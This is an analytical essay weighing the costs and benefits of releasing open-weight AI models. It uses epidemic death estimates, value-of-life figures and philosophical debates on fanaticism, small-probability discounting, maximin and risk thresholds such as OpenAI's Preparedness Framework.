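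Scaling the value to each country's income solves that problem but counts a poor person's death as a smaller loss than a rich person's. A single worldwide value of $3 million treats all deaths equally, but it is less than Americans pay to protect themselves and more than most people could pay. Analysts should therefore publish expected deaths as well as dollar figures, as Righetti does, so that readers can apply their own value.

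A government could also count only the benefits and deaths among its own citizens. If an epidemic killed Americans in proportion to their share of the world's population, about 104,000 of the 2.5 million dead would be American. Suppose Americans received half of the $25 billion in benefits. If the US government valued each American life at $14.2 million, its break-even probability would be 0.85%, over seven times the worldwide figure in the earlier table. Because most of the deaths would be abroad, it could approve a release that did the world more harm than good.

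Another difficulty is that economists derive the value of a statistical life from small risks. Most people who would pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death could not pay $1.42 million to avoid a 1-in-10 chance. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about fears that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, shows how large the totals can become. At $5 million each, six billion lives come to $30 quadrillion, hundreds of times what the world produces in a year. The article nevertheless rejects the judge Richard Posner's use of lower values for deaths with tiny probabilities. It argues that a life is worth the same whatever the chance of losing it, and that cost-benefit analysis should correct people's inconsistent reactions to small risks.

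This objection has limited force for an epidemic with 2.5 million deaths, because each person's added risk is only a few in a million, well within the range where economists have evidence. The dollar total can still leave out some of the harm, since 2.5 million deaths in one year would overwhelm hospitals and disrupt governments in ways that the same number spread over a century would not. If an epidemic killed billions, the societies whose spending habits set the dollar value of a life might not survive, and multiplying deaths by that value would be a poor measure of the loss.

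These problems affect the size of the estimate more than the case for making one. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments can use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to justify preventing catastrophes, without the longtermist premise that the welfare of distant future generations should dominate today's decisions.

### Harms and benefits missing from the sum

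Epidemics also damage the economy. Righetti estimates from past pandemics that this adds a loss of $0.57 million per death, or $1.43 trillion for an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people. Adding this loss to the $8.75 million value per death lowers the break-even probability for $25 billion of benefits only from 0.114% to 0.107%. The loss matters more if the value per death is lower. At $1.3 million, it raises the cost of each death by 44%.

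Economic losses seem to rise more slowly than deaths. In one older study that Righetti cites, a pandemic with 1.4 million deaths cost 0.8% of world output in its first year, one with 14 million cost 2.5%, and one with 142 million cost 10.5%. Deaths increased a hundredfold, but losses only about thirteenfold. Leaving out economic damage is therefore a bigger mistake for small epidemics than for the huge ones that account for most of the expected deaths when the distribution has a heavy tail.

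Dollar losses also understate the harm to poor people, because losing $100 is much worse for them than for a banker. Pandemics tend to cost poorer countries a larger share of their income, and Righetti suggests increasing the economic damage by about a quarter to allow for this. The total still omits long-term illness, lost schooling, and harm from hacking or from attacks by larger groups.

Most of the missing benefits are harder to value in dollars. Tse and colleagues list outside oversight, AI research, wider adoption and the spread of power, but only adoption has a dollar estimate based on observed prices and use. They cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) for the view that such benefits may outweigh the added risk of open release. But the report says this about models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, and adds that the answer depends on how much risk decision-makers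 will tolerate. Tse and colleagues omit the first condition, although their framework is for frontier models, which are the least likely to meet it.

If open weights caused the whole 0.9-point rise, the uncounted benefits would have to be worth $172 billion a year, or about $21 for every person in the world, to close the gap at an average of 2.5 million deaths. If open weights caused a tenth of the rise, there would be a gap only with the heavier tail, and it would be $45 billion. An advocate may believe that independence from a few AI companies is worth that much, and critics would have a specific number to dispute.

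Some missing benefits would reduce the harm itself, because open models can help defenders. A restriction may delay defenders longer than it delays the most capable attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this by giving each group a random waiting time until it finds a substitute for a restricted model. In the baseline case, sophisticated attackers wait 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders 1.43 years. After one year, an attacker has a 61% chance of having a substitute and a defender 50%. Releasing the weights would therefore raise the attacker's chance of access at that point by 39 percentage points and the defender's by 50.

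The people in Righetti's scenario do not fit this pattern. Commey treats low-skilled attackers separately because they are usually unlikely to find a substitute while access is restricted, so a release gives them nearly the full uplift. The argument about delay is stronger for a state or criminal organisation that could steal the weights or train its own model.

Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. These are closer to a developer's real options than a choice between releasing a model or not. Commey assumes a value for the harm from a catastrophe, in invented units, whereas Greenblatt estimates it. In the baseline case, giving defenders a head start of 1.72 years does slightly better than releasing a safeguarded model immediately, and both do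 clearly better than keeping access controlled permanently.

That ranking depends heavily on the inputs. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of values for 13 of them, and safeguarded open weights came out best in 43.6%, the head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the range Commey allowed for each input, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones. The assumed size of the benefits mattered as much as the speed at which attackers found substitutes. Controlled access was best in 31.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the benefit range and 6.5% in the highest.

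Most of Commey's evidence concerns cybersecurity, where a defender with a good model can find and fix flaws. The assumption that low-skilled attackers have few substitutes is also wrong if another developer publishes similar weights.

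## Whether small chances of enormous harm should decide the matter

If open weights cause only a tenth of the rise in risk that Righetti estimated, counting epidemics with more than 100 million deaths can turn a net benefit of $17 billion a year into a net cost of $45 billion. Many people feel that such unlikely events should not outweigh benefits that are nearly certain. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued about this since the eighteenth century.

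### Pascal's mugging

In Bostrom's short dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres. The mugger promises to bring back ten times as much the next day. Pascal refuses because he thinks there is perhaps a 1-in-1,000 chance that the mugger will keep his promise. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times as much, and Pascal refuses again because he doubts the mugger has that much money.

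The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. His expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, and the money in his wallet is worth only one to him. He can find no flaw in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

Pascal could resist the offers of money because he found bigger promises less believable. If the chance of payment falls faster than the promise grows, a bigger promise is worth less on average. This reasoning fails for epidemics if their death tolls follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent below 1, because an epidemic with ten times as many deaths is then less than ten times as rare.

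Philosophers call Pascal's way of choosing *fanaticism*. A fanatic would give up any certain good for any chance, however small, of a sufficiently larger one. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, also defines a negative version, in which it is better to accept a certain loss than to run a tiny risk of a sufficiently larger one. The decision about open weights resembles the negative version, since withholding a model gives up its benefits for certain to avoid a small chance of catastrophe.

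### The argument for accepting fanaticism

Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no limit on how good or bad an outcome can be is committed to fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that people who reject expected value should accept fanaticism too. One of the arguments for it requires only a willingness to make small trades, and *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) presents that argument as a series of deals with the devil.

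1. A dying person has a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life.
2. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. This looks like a good trade, because the reward is ten times as large and almost as likely.
3. The devil next offers 100 years at 99.8%, then 1,000 years at 99.7%, and so on. Each swap looks as good as the first.
4. If every ticket is better than the one before, the last is better than the first. This step assumes that "better than" is transitive: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
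5. After 50,000 swaps the ticket promises a number of years written as 1 followed by 50,000 zeros, but it has less than a one-in-a-billion-trillion chance of working. By step 4 it is still better than the guaranteed year, although its holder will almost certainly die that night.

The same reasoning applies to harms. Most people would accept a slightly higher chance of one death to avoid a slightly lower chance of a thousand deaths. A long enough chain of such choices leads them to accept one certain death to avoid a tiny chance of a vast number of deaths.

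Beckstead and Thomas see only three options: accept the conclusion, which they call being "reckless"; refuse one of the swaps, which they call being "timid"; or deny that "better than" is transitive. They concentrate on the first two and find serious problems with both.

The most natural reason to be timid is that value has an upper limit, so beyond some point extra years of life add almost nothing. But then the value of helping people here depends on how well things are going elsewhere. If distant galaxies already held enough happy people to bring the universe close to the limit, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would hardly matter. A limit also makes a timid person extremely cautious about ordinary risks. Suppose a coin toss gives 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A timid person may refuse to add one second of misery to tails, even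 in exchange for more happy years on heads than there are atoms in a galaxy. If harm has a limit too, another billion deaths make little difference once an epidemic is bad enough. Beckstead and Thomas find this even less plausible than a limit on good outcomes.

Recklessness has different problems. A reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward. They can also construct a gamble that they would value more than any of its possible results, so they would always regret the outcome and want to play again.

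Wilkinson thinks rejecting fanaticism has clearly worse implications than accepting it. One of his arguments involves the ancient Indus Valley civilisation, about which historians know little. Suppose someone rejects fanaticism and judges a particular long shot no better than a safe option. Wilkinson shows that the right kind of uncertainty about how well life went in the Indus Valley can make the long shot the better choice for them, even though neither option affects the past. Yet if they settled the question through research, they would go back to judging the long shot no better, whatever they found. They would know in advance which judgement they would reach with more information, but be unable to adopt it now.

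### Russell's challenge

Russell found that the general principles behind these arguments contradict fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas's point about distant galaxies suggests a rule called *separability*, under which adding the same distant events to two options never changes which is better. Russell tests this rule with a lottery, W, in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads. W creates two happy lives if that happens on the first flip, four on the second, eight on the third, and so on.

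Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities as W but always create one life fewer, so their possible outcomes are one, three, seven and so on. W is therefore better than either of them. Separability then implies that running W in two galaxies is better than running X in one and Y in the other. But an extra coin flip can link the outcomes of X and Y. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. On tails, they swap. X and Y each keep their original probabilities, but together they always create exactly twice as many lives as W, which is the same total as running W in both galaxies with the same outcome.

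Russell thinks we must reject either separability or the assumption that only the number of lives matters. Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument has a similar flaw. It relies on the rule that you should not prefer an option now if you would not prefer it no matter what you learned. Combined with another of Wilkinson's premises, this rule implies that fanaticism is false.

Restricting the rules, for instance to lotteries with finitely many outcomes, repairs both arguments. The restricted rules support fanaticism, but it is hard to see why anyone who has given up the general rules should believe the restricted ones. Russell does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and he concludes that every consistent view is very strange.

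An analyst who counts only people now alive can avoid most of this problem, because fanaticism concerns harms that can grow without limit and an epidemic cannot kill more than about 8 billion people. If each death is valued at $8.75 million, killing everyone would be a loss of $70 quadrillion. The risk of that loss would outweigh benefits of $25 billion a year only if its probability were above about 1 in 2.8 million a year. That threshold is small, but it is billions of times larger than the chance that persuaded Pascal.

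The limit disappears if the analyst also counts everyone who might live in the future. Russell cites an earlier estimate by Bostrom that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one in a trillion trillion would be better than saving 100,000 lives. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) describes a mugger who uses similar reasoning to ask for a pint in a pub. The mugger needs no magic, only plausible facts about how large the future could be and a minute chance that the pint will affect it. People who reject a calculation about open weights as fanatical may have this kind of reasoning in mind, but the $45 billion net cost does not include harm to future generations.

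### The case for ignoring tiny probabilities

One way to avoid Pascal's mugging is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton named this "Nicolausian discounting" in 2019, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714.

Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, defends ignoring very small probabilities by appealing to the limits of human calculation. Everyone agrees that we may ignore outcomes with a probability of exactly zero. But people have limited time and cannot calculate probabilities precisely, so any reasonable rule has to allow a margin of error. On this argument, we may also ignore outcomes whose probability is within that margin of zero.

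Wilkinson replies that the margin would itself need a margin, so if people may ignore probabilities below 1 in 10,000, they should also be allowed to ignore those below 2 in 10,000, then 3 in 10,000, and eventually all of them. Smith's preferred version is compatible with fanaticism, because when there are finitely many outcomes it allows a threshold below the probability of the least likely one. Such a threshold excludes no outcome, so only a fixed threshold would justify refusing the mugger.

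Monton argues from the fact that we live only once. A gambler who takes the same bet millions of times can expect roughly the average payoff, but nobody lives long enough to average out bets with a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of success. This is quite persuasive for a person's own life. Wilkinson thinks it is weaker for moral decisions, because many people's choices affect how the world goes, and their unlikely bets can average out even if one person's cannot. The world has only one population and may see just a few dozen important releases, so averaging works poorly for open-weight models in any case.

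The most obvious problem with a fixed threshold is choosing it. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* lists three proposals. The French naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a danger that reasonable people ignore. The mathematician Condorcet used similar reasoning to choose 1 in 144,768. Monton, who considers the choice partly subjective, suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is 200 billion times smaller than Buffon's threshold.

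Any threshold also treats risks just above it very differently from risks just below it. Someone who used Buffon's threshold would rather accept a 0.9-in-10,000 chance that everyone on Earth dies than a 1.1-in-10,000 chance that one person does. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that people who use a threshold ignore how likely or how bad an outcome is once it falls below that threshold. A developer who had rounded a risk down to zero would see no reason to spend even a dollar to make it a hundred times smaller.

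Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, shows that people who discount small probabilities can also be exploited through a series of trades that each look good to them but together lose them money. In an invented example, a government that uses Buffon's threshold has a contract to buy $100 million of emergency vaccine if a certain virus appears abroad. There is a 1-in-20 chance that the virus will appear, and a 1-in-1,000 chance that it will then cause a $1 trillion disaster at home unless the government has the vaccine. The combined chance of disaster is 1 in 20,000, so the government ignores it and pays $1 million to cancel the contract. If the virus then appears, the chance of disaster rises to 1 in 1,000, which is too high to ignore, and the government buys the vaccine for $100 million. Whether or not the virus appears, the government is $1 million worse off than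 if it had kept the contract.

A government that foresaw that it would change its mind would not pay to cancel. Kosonen considers several ways to avoid exploitation but concludes that the problem undermines the case for discounting.

### The main estimate is above any of these thresholds

The 0.9-point rise in Righetti's scenario, or about 1 in 111 a year, is 90 times Buffon's threshold, which is the highest of the three thresholds. If open weights cause only a tenth of the rise, the added chance is about 1 in 1,100 a year, still nine times Buffon's threshold. Homeowners routinely insure against fires that are less likely than 1 in 111 a year. Rejecting fanaticism is therefore not, by itself, a reason to dismiss the main estimate.

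A chance this small may still feel like no chance at all. Wilkinson cites experiments in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss, and many rated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than a completely safe one. He considers this clearly foolish and concludes that we should not give much weight to intuitions about small probabilities. A release policy that added 0.9 percentage points to each year's risk of an epidemic would create about a 9% chance of an extra epidemic within ten years, which few people would treat as zero.

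### Where the largest epidemics fall

The objection is stronger for the deadliest epidemics. In the Pareto example, about 0.9% of epidemics kill more than 100 million people. Multiplying this by the 0.9-point rise gives an added chance of about 0.008% a year, or 1 in 12,300. Buffon would ignore these epidemics because that chance is just below his threshold, though it is well above Condorcet's.

The answer also depends on the period and on how many releases the analyst considers together.

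| Added event | In one day | In one year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any epidemic in Righetti's scenario | 1 in 41,000 | 1 in 111 | 1 in 12 |
| Epidemic with over 100 million deaths | 1 in 4.5 million | 1 in 12,300 | 1 in 1,200 |
| The same, from one release that causes a tenth of the rise | 1 in 45 million | 1 in 123,000 | 1 in 12,300 |

Buffon's threshold gives different answers for the same danger depending on the period used. An analyst who calculates risk per day would ignore all of it, one who calculates it per year would ignore only the largest epidemics, and one who calculates it per decade would ignore nothing in the first two rows. Buffon's own example has this problem. A 1-in-10,000 chance of dying each day comes to about 3.6% a year, so a 56-year-old may sensibly ignore the danger today and still buy life insurance for the year.

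Risks can also be divided among people. Each person's share of the 0.9-point rise is about 2.7 in a million a year, which is below both Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds. If everyone ignored their share for that reason, together they would ignore 22,500 expected deaths a year.

Beckstead and Thomas offer a partial remedy, although they do not endorse it. Instead of judging each outcome separately, the analyst ranks outcomes from best to worst and ignores those at each end whose total probability is below the threshold. This prevents anyone from making a risk disappear by dividing death tolls into narrower ranges. Applying Buffon's threshold to the added risk each year would exclude epidemics with more than about 67 million deaths and reduce the average from 8.9 million to about 0.8 million. Release would still do more harm than good if open weights caused the whole 0.9-point rise. But the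 analyst would still have to decide whether to apply the threshold to the risk per day, year or decade.

Risk is best assessed over the period and number of releases that a decision covers. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* gives the example of seatbelts. The chance that a seatbelt will save someone's life on a particular drive is minute, but the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash are about 1 in 100. Wearing a seatbelt makes sense as a general habit, whether or not the benefit on a single drive would justify it. Similarly, a government that sets rules for all open releases over many years should look at the combined risk, even if each developer sees only a small part of it. The essay's author warns against concluding from this that a one-in-a-million chance of a large enough payoff justifies any sacrifice.

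Another difficulty, which may matter more, is that discounting rules apply to the total chance of an outcome under each option, not to the difference between the options. The superforecasters in the tournament that Clancy used put the chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity at roughly 0.06% a year between 2030 and 2050. That is already six times Buffon's threshold, so a consistent follower of Buffon would have to count any increase in the probability of such an epidemic. If the world were otherwise safe, the same person could ignore the same increase. This resembles the strange dependence on distant galaxies, except that the other danger is on Earth.

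With Righetti's thinner tail, the added chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100 million people is about 1 in 220,000 a year. That is low enough to ignore under both Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, but such epidemics contribute so few of the expected deaths that ignoring them hardly changes the total.

### Benefits can have tails too

An analyst who includes unlikely catastrophes should also include unlikely successes. Open models might help researchers make a medical advance that saves tens of millions of people, or they might prevent a small group from seizing lasting power. Greenblatt, for example, argues that releasing model weights might slightly reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

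Suppose open weights add a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a benefit worth $1 quadrillion, roughly ten years of world output. This invented benefit is worth $100 billion a year on average. The table adds it to the earlier comparison, using $25 billion for ordinary benefits and $8.75 million per death. The "harm tail" means epidemics in the Pareto example that kill more than 100 million people.

| Rare outcomes included | Net value if open weights cause the whole 0.9-point rise | Net value if they cause a tenth of it |
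|---|---|---|
| Neither tail | −$54 billion | +$17 billion |
| Harm tail only | −$676 billion | −$45 billion |
| Benefit tail only | +$46 billion | +$117 billion |
| Both tails | −$576 billion | +$55 billion |

In either column, an analyst can make release look good or bad by choosing which tail to include. Critics of open models tend to describe the second row, and advocates the third.

Some people respond that the small chances of enormous harm and enormous benefit cancel out. That is a good reply to Pascal's mugger, because Pascal has no more reason to expect a vast reward from handing over his wallet than from refusing. It is less convincing for open weights. Epidemics can kill on this scale, as the Black Death did, and an attacker with a freely available model could plausibly start one. Large benefits are plausible too, since medicine has saved lives on this scale, but there is no reason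 to expect the harm and the benefit to be equal.

Comparison with a closed service particularly weakens the medical argument for open weights. A closed model with good safeguards would refuse most attackers but still serve most medical researchers, so withholding the weights reduces the chance of enormous harm more than the chance of an enormous medical benefit. This is less true if the safeguards also turn away legitimate biologists, or if a medical advance requires researchers to retrain the model.

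Preventing a seizure of power is a better candidate, because it may depend on people having models that no company or government can switch off. If open weights caused the whole 0.9-point rise, the harm tail would cost about $620 billion a year. If openness also reduced the annual chance of lasting tyranny by 1 in 10,000, that would offset the harm only if such a tyranny were as bad as losing about $6.2 quadrillion, or 62 years of world output. If open weights caused a tenth of the rise, the figure would be about six years of world output. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny would be nearly as bad as the end of civilisation could accept even the higher figure. But the 1 in 10,000 is a guess, and open weights could also help a group trying to seize power.

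When the estimates for rare, extreme outcomes on both sides are guesses, the analyst should hold them to the same standard of evidence and publish the result with both, with each alone, and with neither. If the verdict is the same in all four cases, nobody needs to settle the argument about rare outcomes. If it changes, as it does in both columns here, the numbers do not establish whether release is good or bad. The decision then depends on a judgement about which rare outcome is more likely, and the people making it should say so.

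### Three different complaints

People who distrust calculations like these often make three separate complaints: they rely on tiny numbers, the numbers are made up, and they ignore what really matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) similarly treats unbounded value, imprecise probabilities and goods that cannot be compared as distinct challenges to maximising expected utility.

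Someone can object that a probability is too small to matter even when everyone knows the exact figure. A fair coin has about a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of landing heads 50 times in a row, and someone could refuse to bet on that at any price without doubting the number. For open weights, this objection applies only to the largest epidemics, and only if the threshold for ignoring a probability is fairly high.

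A probability of any size can be criticized as made up. This is a serious objection to Righetti's main estimate, since the share of people who would attempt an attack could be ten times higher or lower. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* connects the two complaints by arguing that limits on what we can know about small probabilities justify rounding them down. This argument has some merit, because it is much harder to tell 1 in a million from 1 in a billion than 1% from 10%.

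But zero is also a guess, and the least plausible one here. Even if the true rates of attempted attacks are a tenth of Righetti's values, the added chance of an epidemic is 0.09 percentage points a year. It is better to give a range, compare it with the break-even probability, and look for evidence on the least certain input.

An analyst can also allow for error directly. In Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), a friend advises Pascal to consider that he may be mistaken about his own expected utilities. This matters most when someone compares many rough estimates and acts on the most alarming. That estimate is likely to be too high, because overestimates are more likely to rank highest. The analyst can correct for this by moving it towards more ordinary figures, and further when the evidence is weaker. An estimate based on the tail of a curve fitted to 25 epidemics needs much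 more correction than one based on a count of university graduates.

The complaint that the net-value formula counts only deaths and dollars would remain even if every probability were large and precisely known. The formula ignores whether the victims consented to the risk, whether they shared in the benefits, and whether they died by accident or murder. Suppose one product kills 1,000 of its own users a year, who all knew the danger, and another helps a terrorist kill an average of 1,000 strangers a year. The formula treats these harms as equal, but many people would hold the second developer to a stricter standard. The formula also treats 1,000 certain deaths a year as equal to a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a million deaths, and a cautious government might reject that equivalence.

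Advocates of open models can make the same complaint. If political freedom cannot be converted into lives or money, adding a dollar figure for it to B will not satisfy people who value it. A legislature could instead decide that some uses of AI must remain outside any company's control, then look for the safest way to achieve that. It would still need to estimate the expected deaths under each option to compare them.

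## Deciding under uncertainty when release cannot be undone

A certain 1,000 deaths a year and a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a million deaths have the same expected death toll, so a government that would rather accept the first cannot decide by expected value alone. The International AI Safety Report 2026 allows for such a preference, because it makes the judgment on open release depend partly on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. A government needs a rule to apply its risk tolerance. Philosophers, economists and AI companies have proposed several, which lead to different decisions about open weights.

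### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a more cautious version of expected value in the 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. In the standard theory, a 50% chance of a million dollars adds the same amount to a gamble's value whatever the other outcomes are, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality* explains in assessing the book. Buchak thinks a rational person may let that contribution depend on the rest of the gamble. With two possible outcomes, the formula is:

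value = worst outcome + r(p) × (best outcome − worst outcome)

Here p is the probability of the best outcome, and r is a curve that expresses the decision-maker's attitude to risk. Setting r(p) = p gives ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use r(p) = p². Suppose a health programme has a 50% chance of saving 100 people and otherwise saves nobody. Its expected value is 50 lives, but r(0.5) is 0.25, so the cautious person values the programme as much as saving 25 people for certain.

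The table applies the formula to open weights, using $25 billion of annual benefits and a loss of $21.9 trillion per epidemic. Without release, the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.15%. Release raises it to 1.05% if open weights cause the whole 0.9-percentage-point rise in Righetti's scenario, and to 0.24% if they cause a tenth of it.

| Attitude to risk | Net value if open weights cause a tenth of the rise | Net value if they cause the whole rise |
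|---|---|---|
| Expected value, r(p) = p | +$5 billion | −$172 billion |
| Cautious, r(p) = p² | −$14 billion | −$366 billion |
| Very cautious near certainty, r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p) | −$199 billion | −$1,369 billion |

Squaring the probability of avoiding a rare disaster roughly doubles the disaster's weight. A 99.76% chance of avoiding an epidemic becomes 99.52%, so a 0.24% risk counts as 0.48%. This reverses the result in the middle column, as would any exponent above about 1.27. The adjustment is still modest compared with the elevenfold range of defensible values per death. It also gives about the same extra weight to an epidemic with 1 million deaths as to one with 100 million.

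The last row is much harsher, although under its curve the health programme is worth almost the same, 29 certain lives instead of 25. How someone handles coin tosses is therefore a poor guide to how they should handle a risk of 1 in 1,000.

A more basic problem is that unrelated dangers can change the answer. If the world also faced a 50% yearly chance of some other disaster, squaring would multiply the expected harm from release by only about 1.5. In the middle column, that harm would fall from $39 billion to $30 billion. A release with $35 billion of benefits would then become acceptable, even though the release neither causes nor prevents the other disaster. Applying the rule consistently therefore requires estimating every other large risk before judging any model.

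### Planning for the worst case

A decision-maker using the maximin rule ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, concluded in *Maximin* (2020) that the rule is generally a terrible basis for policy because it tends to reduce well-being.

Sunstein nevertheless found maximin attractive in four situations. In two of them, the worst case is either fairly likely or so bad that it is worth preventing even at a low probability, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis may lead to the same choice. Maximin adds more to cost-benefit analysis when the harms have a fat tail, or when nobody can assign probabilities at all (Knightian uncertainty). Even then, Sunstein advises caution if preventing the worst case would be very expensive or would rule out a "miracle," a small chance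 of an extraordinary benefit.

Righetti's main estimate does not fit Knightian uncertainty, in which probabilities can't be estimated, very well. An input that could be ten times too high or too low is a poor guide, but it is still enough to tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a trillion. Epidemics with billions of deaths are a better fit, because no historical case constrains their probability. Withholding weights also looks like a small sacrifice if it forgoes $25 billion a year, about 0.025% of world output, but a larger one to someone who thinks open models might prevent a lasting tyranny.

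Applied literally, maximin may not support withholding a model. An epidemic could kill billions of people whether or not a developer publishes the model, so both options have the same worst case. To use maximin against release, an opponent has to compare only the disasters that release would add. An advocate can respond with a tyranny that release might have prevented, and the decision then depends on which side imagines the worse disaster.

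The main objection to maximin is that it ignores how likely the worst case is. A government following it would give up $25 billion a year, or even $25 trillion, to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of a slightly worse catastrophe. Maximin is more extreme than fanaticism, because a fanatic requires a larger possible gain as its probability falls.

### Fixed thresholds for harm

AI companies usually work with thresholds instead. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm," which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or costing the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, sets a far lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident.

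Every epidemic in Righetti's model kills at least 10,000 people, which exceeds the death toll in both definitions. In practice, the decision depends on what an AI model can do. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in making known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Because that date is fixed, the baseline doesn't rise with each new release. Before deploying a model rated "High", OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

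OpenAI describes three safeguards against malicious users: monitoring, limiting access to trusted people, and refusals that hold up when users try to manipulate the model. Once the weights are public, OpenAI can no longer monitor use or limit access, and the refusals are easy to remove. OpenAI therefore treats releasing weights as a reason to assess a model again, and says testers should try fine-tuning the model if its weights will be public. It is hard to see how a model rated High could pass unless filtering its training data had removed the dangerous ability, in which case it would probably no longer be rated High. The gpt-oss models passed because OpenAI judged that they stayed below High even after being retrained for misuse.

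A rival's release matters less under this framework than in an expected-value calculation. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI announces the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. If the rival has published weights, OpenAI could loosen the safeguards on a closed service and still meet the last condition, but publishing equally capable weights with refusals that are just as easy to remove would not meet it.

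Tse and colleagues argue that thresholds should be lower for open models than for closed ones, because more people can modify an open model and nobody can supervise them. They would set these thresholds by judgement, considering where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how well society could absorb the damage. Whether a model is acceptable to release could therefore depend on whether laboratories are screening DNA orders at the time. Because anyone can download the weights anywhere, the decision should depend on the whole world's preparedness, which may be much lower than that of the developer's country.

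The case for a threshold is that outsiders can check whether a company has respected it, whereas a company can adjust the inputs of a cost-benefit calculation until it gets the answer it wants. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting such limits to prevent unacceptable risks. It cites advice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to stop development and deployment when catastrophic risks are present, until developers can manage them. With open weights, a developer can follow that advice only before release.

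The strongest objection is that a threshold for harm ignores benefits and takes very little account of probability. Under such a threshold, a model that saved 100,000 lives a year would rate no better than one that saved none. A limit that applies to single incidents also produces odd results. OpenAI's lower definition would cover one attack that killed 51 people but not 100 attacks that killed 40 each.

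A company can also rewrite its own threshold just as the threshold starts to constrain it. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching "Critical", the level above High. The 2025 version was still in use on September 1, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the Astra model Critical for cybersecurity. In that version, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. The threshold did have some effect, since OpenAI paused two weeks of training and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

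### Several catastrophes at once

Governments can apply these rules to open weights in isolation, but they face many other possible catastrophes. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that judging each catastrophe separately can lead to the wrong choice, because preventing all of them may not be worth the cost even if preventing any one of them would be.

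They compare the share of consumption that people would give up permanently to remove a catastrophe, w, with the share that removing it would actually cost, τ. A catastrophe considered alone is worth preventing if w is greater than τ. With several, the benefits add together but the costs multiply. If halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them, the best set of catastrophes to prevent is the one with the highest score on this formula:

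score = (1 + sum of w ÷ (1 − w)) × product of (1 − τ)

Suppose there are two catastrophes, and people would give up 20% of their consumption to remove either one, but preventing each costs 18% of consumption. Doing nothing scores 1. Preventing one scores 1.25 × 0.82, or 1.025, and preventing both scores 1.5 × 0.82 × 0.82, or 1.009. The best policy is to prevent only one. Paying to prevent the first leaves people poorer, so paying to prevent the second is a greater sacrifice. Preventing the second also adds less because the future is already safer.

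The interaction between policies hardly matters for a decision about open weights alone. If the benefits of open weights are $25 billion a year, withholding them costs about 0.025% of world output, and at that scale the formula gives almost the same answer as ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The interaction becomes important when governments plan a whole programme against engineered epidemics, nuclear war, climate change and other disasters, with costs that reach several per cent of consumption. Such a government might find that DNA screening protects it well enough from epidemics that limits on open models would be a poor use of its remaining resources.

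The method is difficult to apply because an analyst needs the probability, severity and cost of prevention for every major catastrophe, and an error in the estimates for one can change the decision about another. The estimates for deliberate epidemics alone are uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction.

### The value of waiting

A developer can keep a model closed for now without committing to withhold it forever. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can release a closed model later but cannot take back one it has released, so only waiting keeps both choices available.

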